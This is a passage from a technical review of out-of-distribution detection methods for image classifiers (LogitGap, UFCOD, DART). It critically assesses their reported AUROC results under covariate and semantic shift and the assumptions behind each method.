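With four photographs per class, LogitGap's average gain is below 0.2 points, and on ImageNet-R it lowers AUROC in three of the four comparisons. The table is therefore less clear than Liang and colleagues' conclusion that LogitGap consistently improves detection. More training data can also make a change in the inputs harder to detect. ID-Like loses five points on average when it gets four photographs per class instead of one, which fits their suspicion that further fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident.

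LogitGap also requires a choice of how many logits to include. This version sets the number using at most 100 ordinary validation images and artificial outliers, made by mixing the features of those images and adding noise. It therefore needs no examples of the shift, but the chosen number may suit the artificial outliers better than real sketches.

### One diffusion model for many tasks

UFCOD, the method in *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026), needs even less training data for each new task (80 to 150 unlabelled in-distribution images), but it also needs a pretrained diffusion model. Li, Qin and colleagues used the same model, trained on small images of faces, for every task without adapting it.

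UFCOD adds noise to an image at ten levels and has the model predict the noise each time. It then computes the sum of the squared predictions and the sum of the squared changes in prediction from one level to the next. These two numbers make each image a point in two dimensions, and UFCOD treats an image as out-of-distribution if its point lies far from those of the reference images. Because there are only two dimensions, about 100 points can cover the region where ordinary images fall fairly well.

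UFCOD averaged an AUROC of 93.7% over 12 pairs of datasets. The strongest competing method, DiffPath, reached 93.1% but used the full training sets. However, UFCOD chooses its reference images to represent the ordinary data as well as possible, so it needs a larger collection to choose from. The benefit of choosing them this way is small, since random selection lowered the average from 87.8% to 86.8% in one comparison.

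None of the 12 pairs isolates covariate shift. Faces, house numbers, textures and everyday objects differ in both class and appearance. The hardest pair was CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have similar-looking photographs of different classes, with an AUROC of 54.7%. *Geometry over Density* concludes that UFCOD suits semantic shifts better than covariate shifts, but this result hardly supports that, because the method failed when the classes changed and the appearance stayed much the same. Its two numbers may mainly reflect appearance. Testing UFCOD on blurred or redrawn images of the same classes would show how well it detects covariate shift.

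### Streams in which everything changes together

A system in use may receive many unlabelled images even when no examples of the shift were available in advance. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* proposes a detector for this case, DART, which aims to find new classes while changes in weather or camera affect images of both known and new classes. DART needs a trained classifier but no stored training data.

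For the first batch, DART computes MSP and splits the images into two groups at the threshold that separates their scores most clearly. It averages the features of each group to get one prototype for known classes and one for new ones. If a later image lies at distance a from the known prototype and b from the new one, its score is

1 − a / (a + b).

An image at distances of 2 and 6 therefore scores 0.75. DART splits each later batch by this score and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the average of its new group. It repeats the calculation in several layers and averages the scores, because noise tends to do more damage in late layers, while blur tends to do more in early ones. Every tenth batch, it uses MSP to check whether the two prototypes have swapped.

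In the main test, each batch contained 100 images from ImageNet classes and 100 from new classes, all with the same severe corruption. DART's average AUROC was 89.1%, against 80.0% for the best of the other methods and 72.8% for MSP. Its AUROC exceeded 92% on four sets of new classes but was only 66.6% on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to resemble ImageNet's in visual complexity. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, DART's AUROC was 77.7%, lower than the 83.6% of another method that adapts to the stream.

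These results depend on having many new-class images in every batch. In a separate test, AUROC was 96.5% when half the images came from known classes and 70.3% when 90% did. Starting with five balanced batches raised AUROC in the 90% case to 96.2%, and kept it at 89.2% even when only 1% of later images came from new classes. But at the usual batch size, this requires arranging for the first five batches to contain 500 images from new classes.

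DART can also process images one at a time after a short warm-up. After a warm-up on ten known and ten new images, it detected plants and animals from iNaturalist with an AUROC of 93.7%, almost as well as with full batches. For scenes from Places, its AUROC was 68.7%, compared with 96.3% with full batches.

The most important assumption is that known-class and new-class images share the same shift. When the known-class images had the most severe corruption and the new-class images the mildest, AUROC fell to 0.3%, meaning DART rated almost every new-class image as more likely to be known than almost every known-class image. The heavily corrupted known-class images probably had lower MSP than the new-class ones, which would cause errors in both the first split and the later check for swapped prototypes. The developers consider such a mismatch unlikely when one camera records everything, but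 it could occur in a system with several cameras if the one with a dirty lens faces the known-class objects.
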